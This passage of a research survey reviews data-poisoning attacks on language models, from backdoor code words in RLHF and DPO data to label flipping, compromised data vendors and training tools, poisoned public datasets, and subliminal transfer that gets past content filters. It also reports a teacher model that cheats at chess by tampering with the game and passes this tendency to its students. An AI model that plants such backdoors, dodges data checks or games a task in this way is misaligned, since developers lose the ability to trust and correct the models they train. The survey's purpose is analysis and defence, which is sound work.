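| 10% | 4,250 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A reward model that reversed all its judgements would score about 27 percent, so at a 5 percent poison rate the reversal was nearly complete. Accuracy on clean data did not fall, so testing on it would again have missed the poisoning. Six other code words, including a single character, worked about as well.

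The assistant was harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned reward models to train chat models with PPO, then compared the chat models' replies to 224 test prompts with and without the code word. The backdoor appeared only when they had poisoned about 5 percent of the data, ten times the rate that had misled the reward model. A rate of 3 percent was enough if PPO ran for two epochs, though the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough if all the poisoned prompts concerned murder, but that backdoor carried over poorly to other harmful subjects.

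PPO resists the attack because it can reinforce a harmful reply only if the model itself produces it. More poison helps the attack by making the reward model more confident and by putting more prompts with the code word into PPO.

The second effect occurs only if the developer reuses annotators' prompts for PPO. Anthropic did this, and Rando and Tramèr assume the developer does. For InstructGPT, however, OpenAI took every PPO prompt from customers. A contractor could have corrupted the reward model, but the code word would probably never have appeared during reinforcement learning unless the contractor had also been a customer.

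In a workforce of 40 equal annotators, one person could not poison 5 percent of the data, since poisoning every record they produced would reach only 2.5 percent. An average member of Anthropic's prolific group, who produced 4 percent, would also fall just short, though the most prolific members may have produced more than 5 percent. Poisoning every record would be reckless, however. The experiment also spread its poison over prompts written by many people, whereas one worker's prompts would be more alike, which might make the backdoor narrower and the pattern easier to notice.

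Rando and Tramèr also report that SFT alone on the preferred replies from the poisoned data did not create a backdoor that carried over to new subjects. This seems to conflict with the results of Souly and colleagues, whose backdoors worked after a few dozen demonstrations. The quality of the poison probably explains the difference. Souly and colleagues paired harmful questions with answers that complied. In HH-RLHF, the "harmful" reply is only the worse of two that a model produced, and it may contain little real help. An annotator who writes the answers isn't limited to such replies.

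A developer can make the attack much harder by having one person write the prompt and another judge the replies. Rando and Tramèr mention this option and note that Anthropic did not explore it. Honest annotators would then judge most of the prompts containing the code word, and their correct labels would train the reward model to ignore the code word. If a prompt writer had one accomplice among 40 annotators, and prompts were assigned at random, the accomplice would judge on average only 1 in 39 of the writer's prompts.

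### DPO and the choice of records

DPO trains the assistant on the pairs directly, so it should be easier to poison. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* with the same red-teaming data and the same combination of a code word and swapped labels. They conclude that poisoning 0.5 percent of the data, about 212 records, is enough.

That figure depends on how the attacker chooses the records. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model on the complete, clean dataset. They ranked all the records by how strongly this model favoured the better reply, and poisoned those at the top. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' replies from 1 to 5. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, after five epochs, the average ratings were:

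| Poison rate | Records chosen at random | Records chosen with the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Random poisoning had no visible effect until the rate reached 4 percent, close to the rate Rando and Tramèr found for PPO. The random results are noisy, since the rating fell when the poisoning rate rose from 4 to 5 percent. Carefully selecting which examples to poison reduced the number required about eightfold.

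An annotator could not make that selection, because the clean model does not exist until the labelling is finished, and by then the annotator can no longer change the records. Training a substitute on public data would not help much, because the most useful records differ from model to model. Llama 2's top records had almost no overlap with those of Mistral and Gemma, which are of similar size. The 0.5 percent figure therefore applies to an insider or intruder who can edit the finished dataset, and the random column is a better guide to what an annotator could do.

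Pathmanathan and colleagues also swapped labels without adding a code word, which is all an annotator who only rates responses can do. Making the model generally harmful this way required swapping a very large share of the labels. Swapping 25 percent, carefully chosen, had about the same effect as swapping 50 percent at random. This agrees with the loss calculation for swaps without a code word.

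### Attacks that only flip labels

Several recent papers examine how few labels an attacker needs to flip if the prompts and answers stay unchanged. *SAFER* (2025), a study of safety features inside reward models, cites an attack in which Wu and colleagues flipped only 0.3 percent of labels. They chose the records to flip with a search that used gradients or each record's distance from a target.

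Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, explain why such savings are possible. Suppose the developer trains only the last layer of the reward model. For each comparison i, let φᵢ be the difference between the two answers' internal features, and θᵢ the probability that the label favours the first answer. The best-fitting reward model then depends on the labels only through the sum

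θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_Nφ_N

Any two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model. An attacker who has a set of label flips that works can therefore search for a smaller set with the same sum. The search succeeds more often when the records greatly outnumber the features, because many label sets then produce the same model.

Kusaka and colleagues started from an existing attack that flips 5 percent of labels to make a model's answers longer. Their method removed 20 to 30 percent of the flips on the full HH-RLHF dataset (160,800 comparisons) and 8 to 13 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF, which is less than half that size. With fewer flips, the attack was often weaker. For one HH-RLHF model, the increase in answer length fell from 55 to 27 percent.

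One paper on label-flipping attacks describes its attacker as an annotator who can change only labels, and calls this arguably the most realistic case. But it also assumes that the annotator has the whole labelled dataset and knows how the reward model represents each answer. Even after the method reduces the number of flips needed, the attack on HH-RLHF takes at least 5,600. If 40 annotators split the dataset equally, each would label only 4,020 comparisons, and the flips the method selects could be anywhere in the dataset.

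Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study DPO with a simplified model whose log probabilities are linear in fixed features. In such a model, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. An attacker who wants training to end at a particular target model must find flips whose shifts cancel the gradient that the clean data would produce there. If g is that gradient and β is the DPO parameter, each shift has length at most 2β, so the attack needs at least

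‖g‖ / 2β

flips. A target further from what the clean data supports usually has a larger g and so needs more flips. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with K flips can succeed, however cleverly the attacker chooses them.

Their experiments show that an algorithm can find a small set of flips when one exists. They first picked the flips, 7 among 50 comparisons or 10 among 401, used them to define the target, and then ran the algorithm to recover them. The experiments don't show that a target an attacker would care about can ever be reached with so few flips. Ten of 401 is 2.5 percent, the same as one person's share in a workforce of 40, but the attacker needs to flip those particular ten. If the developer assigned comparisons at random, the chance that all ten would go to one chosen annotator is less than one in a quadrillion.

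In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, the same three researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), propose a defence that scores each comparison by how far flipping its label would shift the gradient. The score is the same whether or not the label is honest, so the developer can delete the K highest-scoring comparisons, or give them less weight, without knowing who the attacker is. The developer needs an upper limit for K, which annotators' shares could supply. The defence also loses some of the most informative honest data. In their experiments, deletion helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-scoring pairs. However, the general bound they prove allows at least as large a gradient error as K flips could cause with no defence, because it also counts the error from deleting good data.

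### Checks on annotators

None of these papers documents an annotator deliberately poisoning a commercial model, but there is better evidence that poor work gets past the checks. Bai and colleagues did not filter workers by the quality of their labels. They spot-checked the workers' writing, assuming that people who wrote interesting messages would also be good judges, and banned a few workers for very poor data. When they later compared labels, their researchers agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Checking the writing could still have caught an odd code word that recurred in one worker's prompts, but it would not have caught dishonest labels.

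Larger operations have had problems with fraud. In June 2025 the magazine Inc. reported, based on internal documents, that contractors for Scale AI had flooded a Google project with spam in 2023 and 2024. The project was supposed to use experts, but people submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot text, and many of them were paid. Scale AI replied that it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received the data. Sellers also advertise annotators' accounts on social media, so the person who passed a platform's screening may not be the person doing the work. Someone who buys or rents several accounts, or opens them under false names, gains the voting power shown in the table of accomplices.

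These cases involve spammers, who want to earn money for little effort and produce a lot of obviously bad work. A saboteur would do most tasks well and keep the bad ones plausible, so a system that pays for gibberish is unlikely to stop a saboteur. However, a saboteur has to stay assigned to the right project long enough to affect the data. An intruder who breaches the company that employs the annotators doesn't need an assignment and can edit the records directly.

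### Honest disagreement as cover

Dishonest labels are harder to detect than poisoned demonstrations, which contain a harmful answer or strange phrase that an auditor can see. A dishonest label can pass for an honest opinion because honest annotators' opinions vary a great deal, even from one day to the next.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how consistently annotators scored similar items in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, which both use a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a pair of very similar items as inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56 percent of their pairs, and the median PluriHarms annotator on 37 percent. Only 20 percent of all PRISM pairs were inconsistent, so annotators with many pairs must have been more consistent. One person rated the same exchange of greetings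 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave two wordings of the same dangerous request harm scores of 100 and 0.

This noise would hide a careful attacker. Suppose honest annotators agree with each other 73 percent of the time, as at OpenAI. An attacker who reverses 10 percent of their labels at random will agree with colleagues about 68 percent of the time. The developer needs about 370 comparisons that a colleague has also labelled before that gap reaches two standard errors. If the attacker reverses only 2 percent, the gap is less than one percentage point, and the developer needs about 9,300 such comparisons. An average member of Anthropic's prolific group supplied about 6,500 comparisons in total. These estimates also assume that all honest annotators agree with colleagues at the same rate. An attacker who reversed labels only on comparisons where colleagues split evenly would not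 lower their own agreement rate.

Removing annotators who seem unreliable can change a dataset's labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Less consistent annotators also tended to rate content as less harmful. An attacker who wants a model to tolerate harmful requests would push ratings in the same direction, and so would look like a careless but honest worker. Background checks offer little help, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

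One remedy that Ghafouri and colleagues suggest is repeating items to test whether people give the same answer twice. This works against carelessness but could favour a saboteur, because a rater who always prefers the reply that praises a certain company will be more consistent than most. To find that person, the developer has to think of the right subject and compare each annotator's choices on it with everyone else's. This also requires records of who labelled what, which a developer who buys finished data may never receive.

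## Data vendors and annotation software

A laboratory that buys finished data sees the files but little of the work behind them. The vendor recruits the workers, passes on or rewrites their instructions, checks their work, and merges and delivers the results. Someone who controls the vendor's systems can alter records that hundreds of honest people wrote. In the formula for the achievable count, n becomes the whole batch, and q rises because the vendor's staff do the first review.

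A vendor holds the complete dataset before delivery, so it could carry out some attacks that would be impractical for an annotator. For example, it could train a model on the clean data and use that model to choose which comparisons to poison, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did.

A vendor can poison data even when all its annotators are honest. For example, a project manager could add a line to the instructions telling annotators to prefer answers that recommend a specific product. The annotators would follow it and agree with one another, so comparing their choices wouldn't reveal the poisoning. Training a model to show a behaviour without a trigger usually requires poisoning a large share of the data, and one added line could do that.

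Large vendors also work for several laboratories at once. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to produce training data, has OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). American vendors supply Chinese laboratories as well. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms (cited in EconoTimes, *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*). An intruder at one vendor might therefore reach competing models in two countries, but would have to poison each customer's data separately.

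### From task brief to delivery

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about people who train AI, follows a Mercor worker called Katya. She signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. Several hundred people on her project wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. Other workers then reviewed the records. Managers called the customer only "the client", which makes it hard for a worker to target a particular laboratory, though the managers presumably know who the client is.

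A batch like this passes through several hands, and someone could alter it at each step.

| Step | Who could alter the data | What they could change | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task brief | Project managers | Instructions and criteria that every worker follows | Comparing the workers' copy with the laboratory's |
| Recruitment | Recruiters, applicants with false identities | Who gets the work | Repeated identity checks |
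| Writing and rating | Workers | Their own records | Review by someone else |
| Review | Reviewers | Other people's records, under the name of corrections | A log of every edit |
| Merging | Engineers, or anyone with their passwords | Any record, and how many copies of it the file holds | Comparison with the original submissions |
| Storage and transfer | Anyone with write access | Any record | A digital fingerprint taken before transfer |
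| Loading for training | The training software | Any record, after all checks on the file | Inspecting the data as the training program uses it |

Merging is probably the best point for an attacker to insert a backdoor, because human review is over and the attacker can spread the poison across many workers' records so that no single worker looks suspicious. Suppose an intruder changes 90 records in a batch of 10,000 demonstrations, enough for the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A laboratory that reads 100 records at random, and recognises any poisoned one it reads, has a 40 percent chance of missing them all. Reading 500 reduces that chance to 1 percent.

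Reading 500 records costs little compared with the price of some data. A single record of user behaviour can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or roughly $150 to $440, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry. Recognising a poisoned record is harder than paying for the review, especially if the record's trigger looks like ordinary text.

### The Mercor breach

The best-documented break-in at a data vendor began with LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. On 24 March 2026, someone bypassed the library's normal release process and uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers install software. They stayed there for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The planted code searched for passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials and sent them to a server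 outside the project. LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack started with Trivy, a security scanner used in their release process.

Nolan (2026) reported on 2 April, in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, that Mercor had confirmed a breach. The company called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack and said outside investigators were at work. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Fortune's questions about these claims.

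The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives more detailed figures, drawn from court filings and the hackers' own statements: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. The database may have included the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. The Next Web dates the malicious LiteLLM versions to 27 March, but the project's own account is more reliable because it gives the time to the minute. It is uncertain who broke into Mercor. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* describes evidence pointing to TeamPCP, the group linked to the LiteLLM attack, despite the claims made under the Lapsus$ name.

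Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, two sources told Wired (*Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach*, 2026). OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary data, and told reporters that its users' data was unaffected, according to Benzinga. Anthropic had made no public comment by 4 April, although GRC Report lists it among the companies reviewing their exposure. Meta had still not resumed work in late July, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

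### Theft, tampering and open documents

All of these accounts concern data that outsiders may have copied, with no reports of altered training records. That is limited reassurance, because a stolen database password or cloud key often gives write access as well as read access. An investigation into what data left the network could also miss a few dozen edits to the records inside it. To rule out such edits, Mercor or its customers would have to compare the delivered files with copies that the intruders could not reach.

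Even a theft that alters no data could help someone poison data later. Wired's sources worried about exposure of the laboratories' methods, and The Next Web mentions criteria for selecting data and protocols for labelling it. An attacker could use these to write records in the expected format and avoid whatever the reviewers look for. Project plans could also reveal which subjects a laboratory's data barely covers, and attacks like those in PoisonForge work best on such subjects.

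If the hackers really have the identity documents and interview videos, an attacker could use them to impersonate people whom Mercor had already screened and gain several annotator accounts. Internal messages might then show the attacker which client each project served, information that Katya's managers had kept from her.

Scale AI had exposed similar material the year before without any break-in. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI kept documents about its work for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The reporters viewed 85 of them, totaling thousands of pages. Some were confidential manuals that explained what Google thought was wrong with its chatbot Bard and how contractors should fix it.

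Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files. The editable files that Business Insider described seem to have held details about contractors, such as e-mail addresses and suspicions of cheating, rather than training records. Changing those details could still have cleared a dishonest worker or got an honest one dismissed. If an instruction manual had been editable, an outsider could have slanted the work of everyone who used it. Business Insider found no sign of a breach, and Scale AI said it had switched off public sharing.

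### Records bought from closed companies

Vendors have also started to buy records that were not written for AI training. When the transcription company cielo24 closed, it sold 13 years of Slack messages, e-mails and work tickets, according to a Forbes report quoted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. SimpleClosure, the firm that helped it shut down, now runs a marketplace for such sales. It has handled more than 150 deals, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One buyer, the data vendor Surge AI, uses the records to build simulated workplaces where AI agents practise tasks.

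Mercor is looking for such records too. According to 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), it offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of Warmly, a startup that another company was about to acquire, but the founder refused. In August 2026 Mercor bid $7.5 million for the records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines and lost to Google, which offered $10 million. Spirit's archive holds about 100 million e-mails and 500 million Teams messages.

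An ordinary employee could poison only a very small share of an archive that size. Someone who wrote 20 messages each working day for five years would have written about 25,000 of the 600 million. If Google built 10,000 tasks from the archive, each using ten messages chosen at random, the tasks would include about four of that person's messages. At a ten-person startup, the same employee might have written a tenth of the archive.

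The seller has much more control. The owner of a failing startup could add or rewrite any message before handing over the archive, and the buyer would have no independent copy to compare it with. Firms that remove personal information could also edit every message. For the Spirit sale, an independent company chosen and paid by Google was to delete names and e-mail addresses before delivery, according to 虎嗅网's *公司倒闭后，如何靠卖员工数据赚钱* (2026). The deletion would also remove a trigger that looked like a name.

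None of the reports on this trade describes planted messages. Planted text would also have less effect in a simulated workplace than in a demonstration, because the model would read it as background rather than learn to imitate it.

Sama, a data vendor that once worked for Meta and OpenAI, is liquidating its assets, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). A failed vendor's archive could contain former customers' instructions and quality checks, which those customers would want deleted rather than sold.

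### Training software that flips labels

Training software can poison data that was clean when the customer received it. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes an attacker who publishes an RLHF tool, or alters an existing one, and waits for developers to use it on their own data. Such tools are popular. TRL, an open-source library, had more than eight million downloads by early 2025.

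The altered tool contains a classifier that searches the customer's preference data for the attacker's chosen subject. If the classifier finds nothing relevant, training runs normally, so most customers would notice no difference. If it finds relevant comparisons, the tool swaps the preferred and rejected answers in some or all of them, then runs RLHF as usual on the altered data. The attack needs no trigger, and the customer's original file stays unchanged.

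Entezami and Naseh tested the effect of flipping preference labels in a scenario where a customer wants a model to produce less hate speech. They took 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, of which their classifier flagged a quarter as containing hate speech, and flipped the labels on different shares of that quarter. They measured how often two small reward models, built on DistilBERT and GPT-2, ranked answers correctly on the HH-RLHF test set.

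| Share of hate-speech comparisons flipped | Approximate records | Accuracy, DistilBERT | Accuracy, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 25% | 390 | 63.66% | 65.61% |
| 50% | 770 | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 75% | 1,160 | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| 100% | 1,550 | 59.08% | 63.36% |

If hate speech is equally common in the test set, reversing all of a model's answers on that subject would lower its accuracy by about 8 percentage points. DistilBERT's accuracy fell by 6.7 points and GPT-2's by only 3.3. A customer with no clean model for comparison might blame either drop on noisy data. If the same tool also ran the test, it could flip the test labels and hide the drop completely.

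In the second half of the experiment, the researchers used the poisoned reward models to train three versions of GPT-2, with 117 to 762 million parameters, and then scored the trained models' answers with a clean reward model. The scores generally fell, and Entezami and Naseh report a significant change even when they flipped only a quarter of the targeted comparisons. However, the pattern varied between models, and they did not count how many answers contained hate speech. The scores are also a rough measure, since the clean reward model ranks only about two in three test pairs correctly.

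They also argue that the poisoned reward models encourage hate speech, since these models gave higher scores than the clean ones to a set of texts related to it. This argument is weaker because the standard loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten points to every score would leave a reward model's preferences unchanged, so average scores from separately trained models are not comparable.

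The experiment shows that software can carry out a targeted attack without access to the annotators or the vendor. The attack required flipping between 6 and 25 percent of the dataset, but a tool that processes every record can make that many flips as easily as it can make ten.

The LiteLLM attack makes the scenario more plausible, since intruders got malicious code into a widely used library. Code that flips labels could be harder to detect, because it would not need to send anything over the network, as the LiteLLM code did to steal credentials. However, the malicious versions were available for less than an hour, and users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected because it installs pinned versions of its components.

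### Checks on delivered data

Laboratories rarely publish their contracts with vendors. Palazzolo's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* reports that the contracts vary and that some laboratories, such as Anthropic, have tried many startups. Using many vendors reduces the damage that one careless vendor can do. It helps less against backdoors, because every new vendor is another company that could supply the few dozen poisoned records a backdoor needs.

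Developers use ablation to check data, training a model with and without a batch and comparing the results. 虎嗅网 reports that they now test purchased data this way and blacklist vendors whose data is very poor. Ablation is good at finding useless data, but a backdoored batch could pass because nobody knows which trigger to try.

A vendor's statement about who wrote the data is a weak safeguard. 虎嗅网 relays unconfirmed reports of experts vouching for synthetic data.

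Software projects have better-developed ways to show that a file is genuine. After the attack, LiteLLM calculated a digital fingerprint, called a SHA-256 hash, for each of its recent releases and compared their contents with the original source code. Changing even one character of a file changes its hash. A vendor could send the laboratory a file's hash through a separate channel so that the laboratory could check that nobody had altered the file on the way.

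To detect changes made during merging, the vendor would have to hash each record when the worker submits it and log every later correction. The laboratory could then trace each difference between the submitted and delivered records to a named reviewer, as long as an intruder could not also rewrite the log. A hash of the finished file would not reveal these changes, because the vendor would calculate it after merging.

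## Published datasets and model-written data

Developers also train on free public datasets, usually without dealing with the people who made them. Alpaca, a widely reused one, pairs 52,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. The uploader, who can change any record, can poison a dataset like this, and so can whoever controls the model that wrote the answers.

### From upload to training mixture

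Most of these datasets are on public hubs such as Hugging Face. Someone uploads a set of demonstrations or preference pairs. Another team filters it for duplicates, licences and length, combines it with dozens of others, and publishes the mixture for people to train on or merge into a larger one. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of FLAN-PaLM, a Google model whose developers combined over a thousand open datasets.

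An uploader writes whole records but cannot decide who uses them. In the formula for the achievable count, the uploader chooses n and p, but s is zero for any developer who doesn't use the dataset. An attacker therefore has a reason to make most of the records good, so that the dataset improves benchmark scores and developers want to train on it.

If an uploader poisons 100 of a dataset's 5,000 records, merging the whole dataset into a larger clean one lowers the poison rate below 2% but keeps all 100 poisoned records. Merging only a sample of the dataset usually lowers the number of poisoned records too.

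| What happens to the dataset | Poisoned records | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded on its own | 100 | 2% of 5,000 |
| Copied whole into a mixture | 100 | 0.1% of 100,000 |
| Mixture merged into a set the size of Olmo 3 Instruct's | 100 | 0.005% of 2.15 million |
| Only a random fifth of the mixture merged | about 20 | 0.001% of 2.15 million |

Merging datasets offers little protection against triggered behaviour, because the number of poisoned records needed barely changes as the dataset grows. A hundred poisoned demonstrations might still be enough in the largest set, although Souly and colleagues tested fine-tuning sets of at most 100,000 records. If a developer combines two mixtures that both contain the upload and doesn't remove duplicates, the merged set will contain every poisoned record twice.

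An uploader can also wait until a dataset is popular and then edit it. Hugging Face keeps each version under an identifier that depends on its contents. Developers who pin a version by giving its identifier when downloading always get the same files, while those who ask for the latest version get whatever the uploader last put there. Pinning blocks later edits but doesn't remove any poison already present. A mixture built from a poisoned version also stays poisoned after the uploader or the hub deletes the original.

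### A hundred examples in contributed tasks

Wan and colleagues were the first to show that poisoning a few contributed datasets can affect a model's behavior on tasks the attacker never touched. They attacked the Tk-Instruct models, which were trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of tasks that anyone could add to.

In the main experiment, Wan and colleagues trained models on ten datasets for judging sentiment or toxicity, with roughly 500 examples each, and poisoned five of them. Each poisoned example was a negative text that mentioned a certain film character and was labeled positive. They tested the models on 13 other tasks, using negative texts that mentioned the same character. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2 percent of the training set, the 3-billion-parameter model judged 92.8 percent of these texts positive. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not change.

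The attack also worked, though less well, with correctly labeled texts, which a human reviewer would have no reason to reject. A hundred positive texts with positive labels produced a 55.6 percent error rate, and 400 produced 77.6 percent.

To choose good poison, Wan and colleagues reasoned from a much simpler model that adds up a weight for each phrase. If the trigger phrase appears c times in a text and the weights sum to s, training on that text with a positive label pushes the trigger's weight up in proportion to

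c / (1 + eˢ)

The push is strongest when the phrase appears often and the text otherwise looks negative. A text with three mentions and s = −2 pushes about 22 times as hard as one with a single mention and s = 2. The researchers searched existing datasets for texts that met both conditions, using a language model's prediction in place of s. The search needs no access to the victim's model, so an ordinary uploader could do it.

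A more ambitious attack was meant to make the model fail at any task whenever the phrase appeared. Its effect depended on how many tasks contained poisoned examples. Wan and colleagues spread 756 poisoned examples over different numbers of the 756 training tasks, then measured how far scores on new tasks fell when they inserted the phrase. Scores fell by 10.6 points when all the poisoned examples were in two tasks, compared with 8.1 for an unpoisoned model, and by 43 to 46 points when the same number were spread over 36 tasks. An uploader with one or two datasets would therefore have achieved very little, and would have needed to contribute to many tasks, perhaps from several accounts.

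Filtering worked only partly. Wrongly labelled examples tend to have a high loss early in training, so the researchers trained a model for two epochs and deleted the 6.3 percent of examples with the highest loss, which removed half the poison. After retraining, the error rate fell to 35.2 percent and ordinary accuracy fell by 3 percent. The filtering had to be done early, because after six epochs the model had learned the poison too, and removing half the poison would have meant deleting 53.2 percent of the data. Stopping training after two epochs cut the error rate more, to 21.4 percent, but lowered accuracy by 4.5 percent.

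Later work has moved from classification to chat. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, poisoned 20 percent of Alpaca so that a trigger would make models rude or make them refuse. They then trained the models further on 128 clean records, few enough for a person to check. In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the success rate of the rudeness backdoor fell only from 96 to 94 percent when the trigger was a certain grammatical pattern, but from 84 to 2 percent when it was a writing style.

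Kim and Lee's own defence is to plant several harmless backdoors and then train the model to ignore them, in the hope that it will ignore the attacker's too. In the tests of rudeness, the attack's success rate fell below 1 percent for every trigger. The defence also lowered Qwen3-8B's clean accuracy to between 77 and 81 percent, compared with 90 percent for an unpoisoned model. The tests used a 20 percent poison rate, which is far higher than an uploader could maintain in a large mixture, so they may overstate how hard real backdoors are to remove.

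Li and colleagues found in their tests that training on benign examples can weaken an assistant's refusals, so bad behaviour after training on a public dataset does not prove that someone poisoned it.

### Models that write the answers

Whoever controls a model could poison the data it writes. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 32B all wrote answers for Olmo 3, so OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba were each in a position to influence it. Anyone who can add a hidden instruction before the model answers, as in the AutoPoison experiments, could also poison the data. The instruction can affect every answer, so very high poison rates are possible.

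One version of this attack, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning, leaves nothing in the text for a reader to find. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and train a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the remaining numbers without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

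A content filter misses this because the teacher's preference affects only how often it picks one number over another. The student can learn from those small differences because it started with the same weights as the teacher. The internal change that makes the model prefer owls also makes the teacher's numbers slightly more probable, so training on the numbers pushes the student towards that change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the change as a fixed direction in the model's internal activations. In tests of ten traits, shifting a model's activations in the relevant direction lowered its loss on the teacher's text most reliably when the direction and the text came from the same model.

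The effect usually disappears when the student and teacher have different base models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated instructions. Training a Qwen student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 percent, no better than before, although it reached 80.9 percent when trained directly on letter counting.

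This limits who could use the attack. An attacker could not expect number lists from GPT-4.1 to change Olmo, for example. But many developers fine-tune the same few open models, so an attacker could build a teacher from one of them and publish its answers. A laboratory may also meet the condition if its current model writes training data for a successor.

*Beyond Owls* shows that backdoors can also pass through numbers. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for the others. These students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible tokens at each step, which downloaded text does not include. With text alone, the researchers needed 4.5 million sequences, more than twice the size of Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT set,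 and the rate peaked at 17 percent before falling to 8.5 percent.

In another experiment, the teacher tended to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. This result also relied on the teacher's probabilities.

The training method matters too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA training, but Feng and colleagues argue that full training needs more data. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest LoRA setting named the cat 87 percent of the time, against 3 percent for a student that updated all its weights. With 500,000 sequences, full training also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 sequences for up to 40 epochs did not make up for the missing data. Feng and colleagues' explanation is more convincing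 because they tuned the learning rate for each setting, which the earlier comparison had not done.

### Transfer between different models

Several 2026 results weaken the rule that teacher and student must share a base model. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models through numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences for trees and colours passed between small models of different sizes and families when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities.

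The most practical result uses ordinary text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to feel positive about a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer Alpaca's instructions briefly. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, and every answer in which another model, told about the attack, detected the slightest positive sentiment in any of three readings. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching short answers, but training GPT-4.1 on data from Google's Gemma 3 still changed its preferences. The table shows the share of questions about favourites that GPT-4.1 answered with the target, after the researchers applied a further defence to the data.

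| Target | Random 10% removed | Removed by a judge that knew the attack | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

After testing 11 defences, Draganov and colleagues conclude, slightly too strongly, that nobody can filter the poison out. A classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 Mini, but it failed against the other three targets, and a real defender would not have such samples.

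Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work that traced the effect to subtle cues in the wording, which people and language models can often spot when they read the data. Such cues could work across models because the models learn similar associations from human text. The finding also suggests that a developer could recognise that a dataset is slanted and reject all of it, even if deleting suspicious records does not help.

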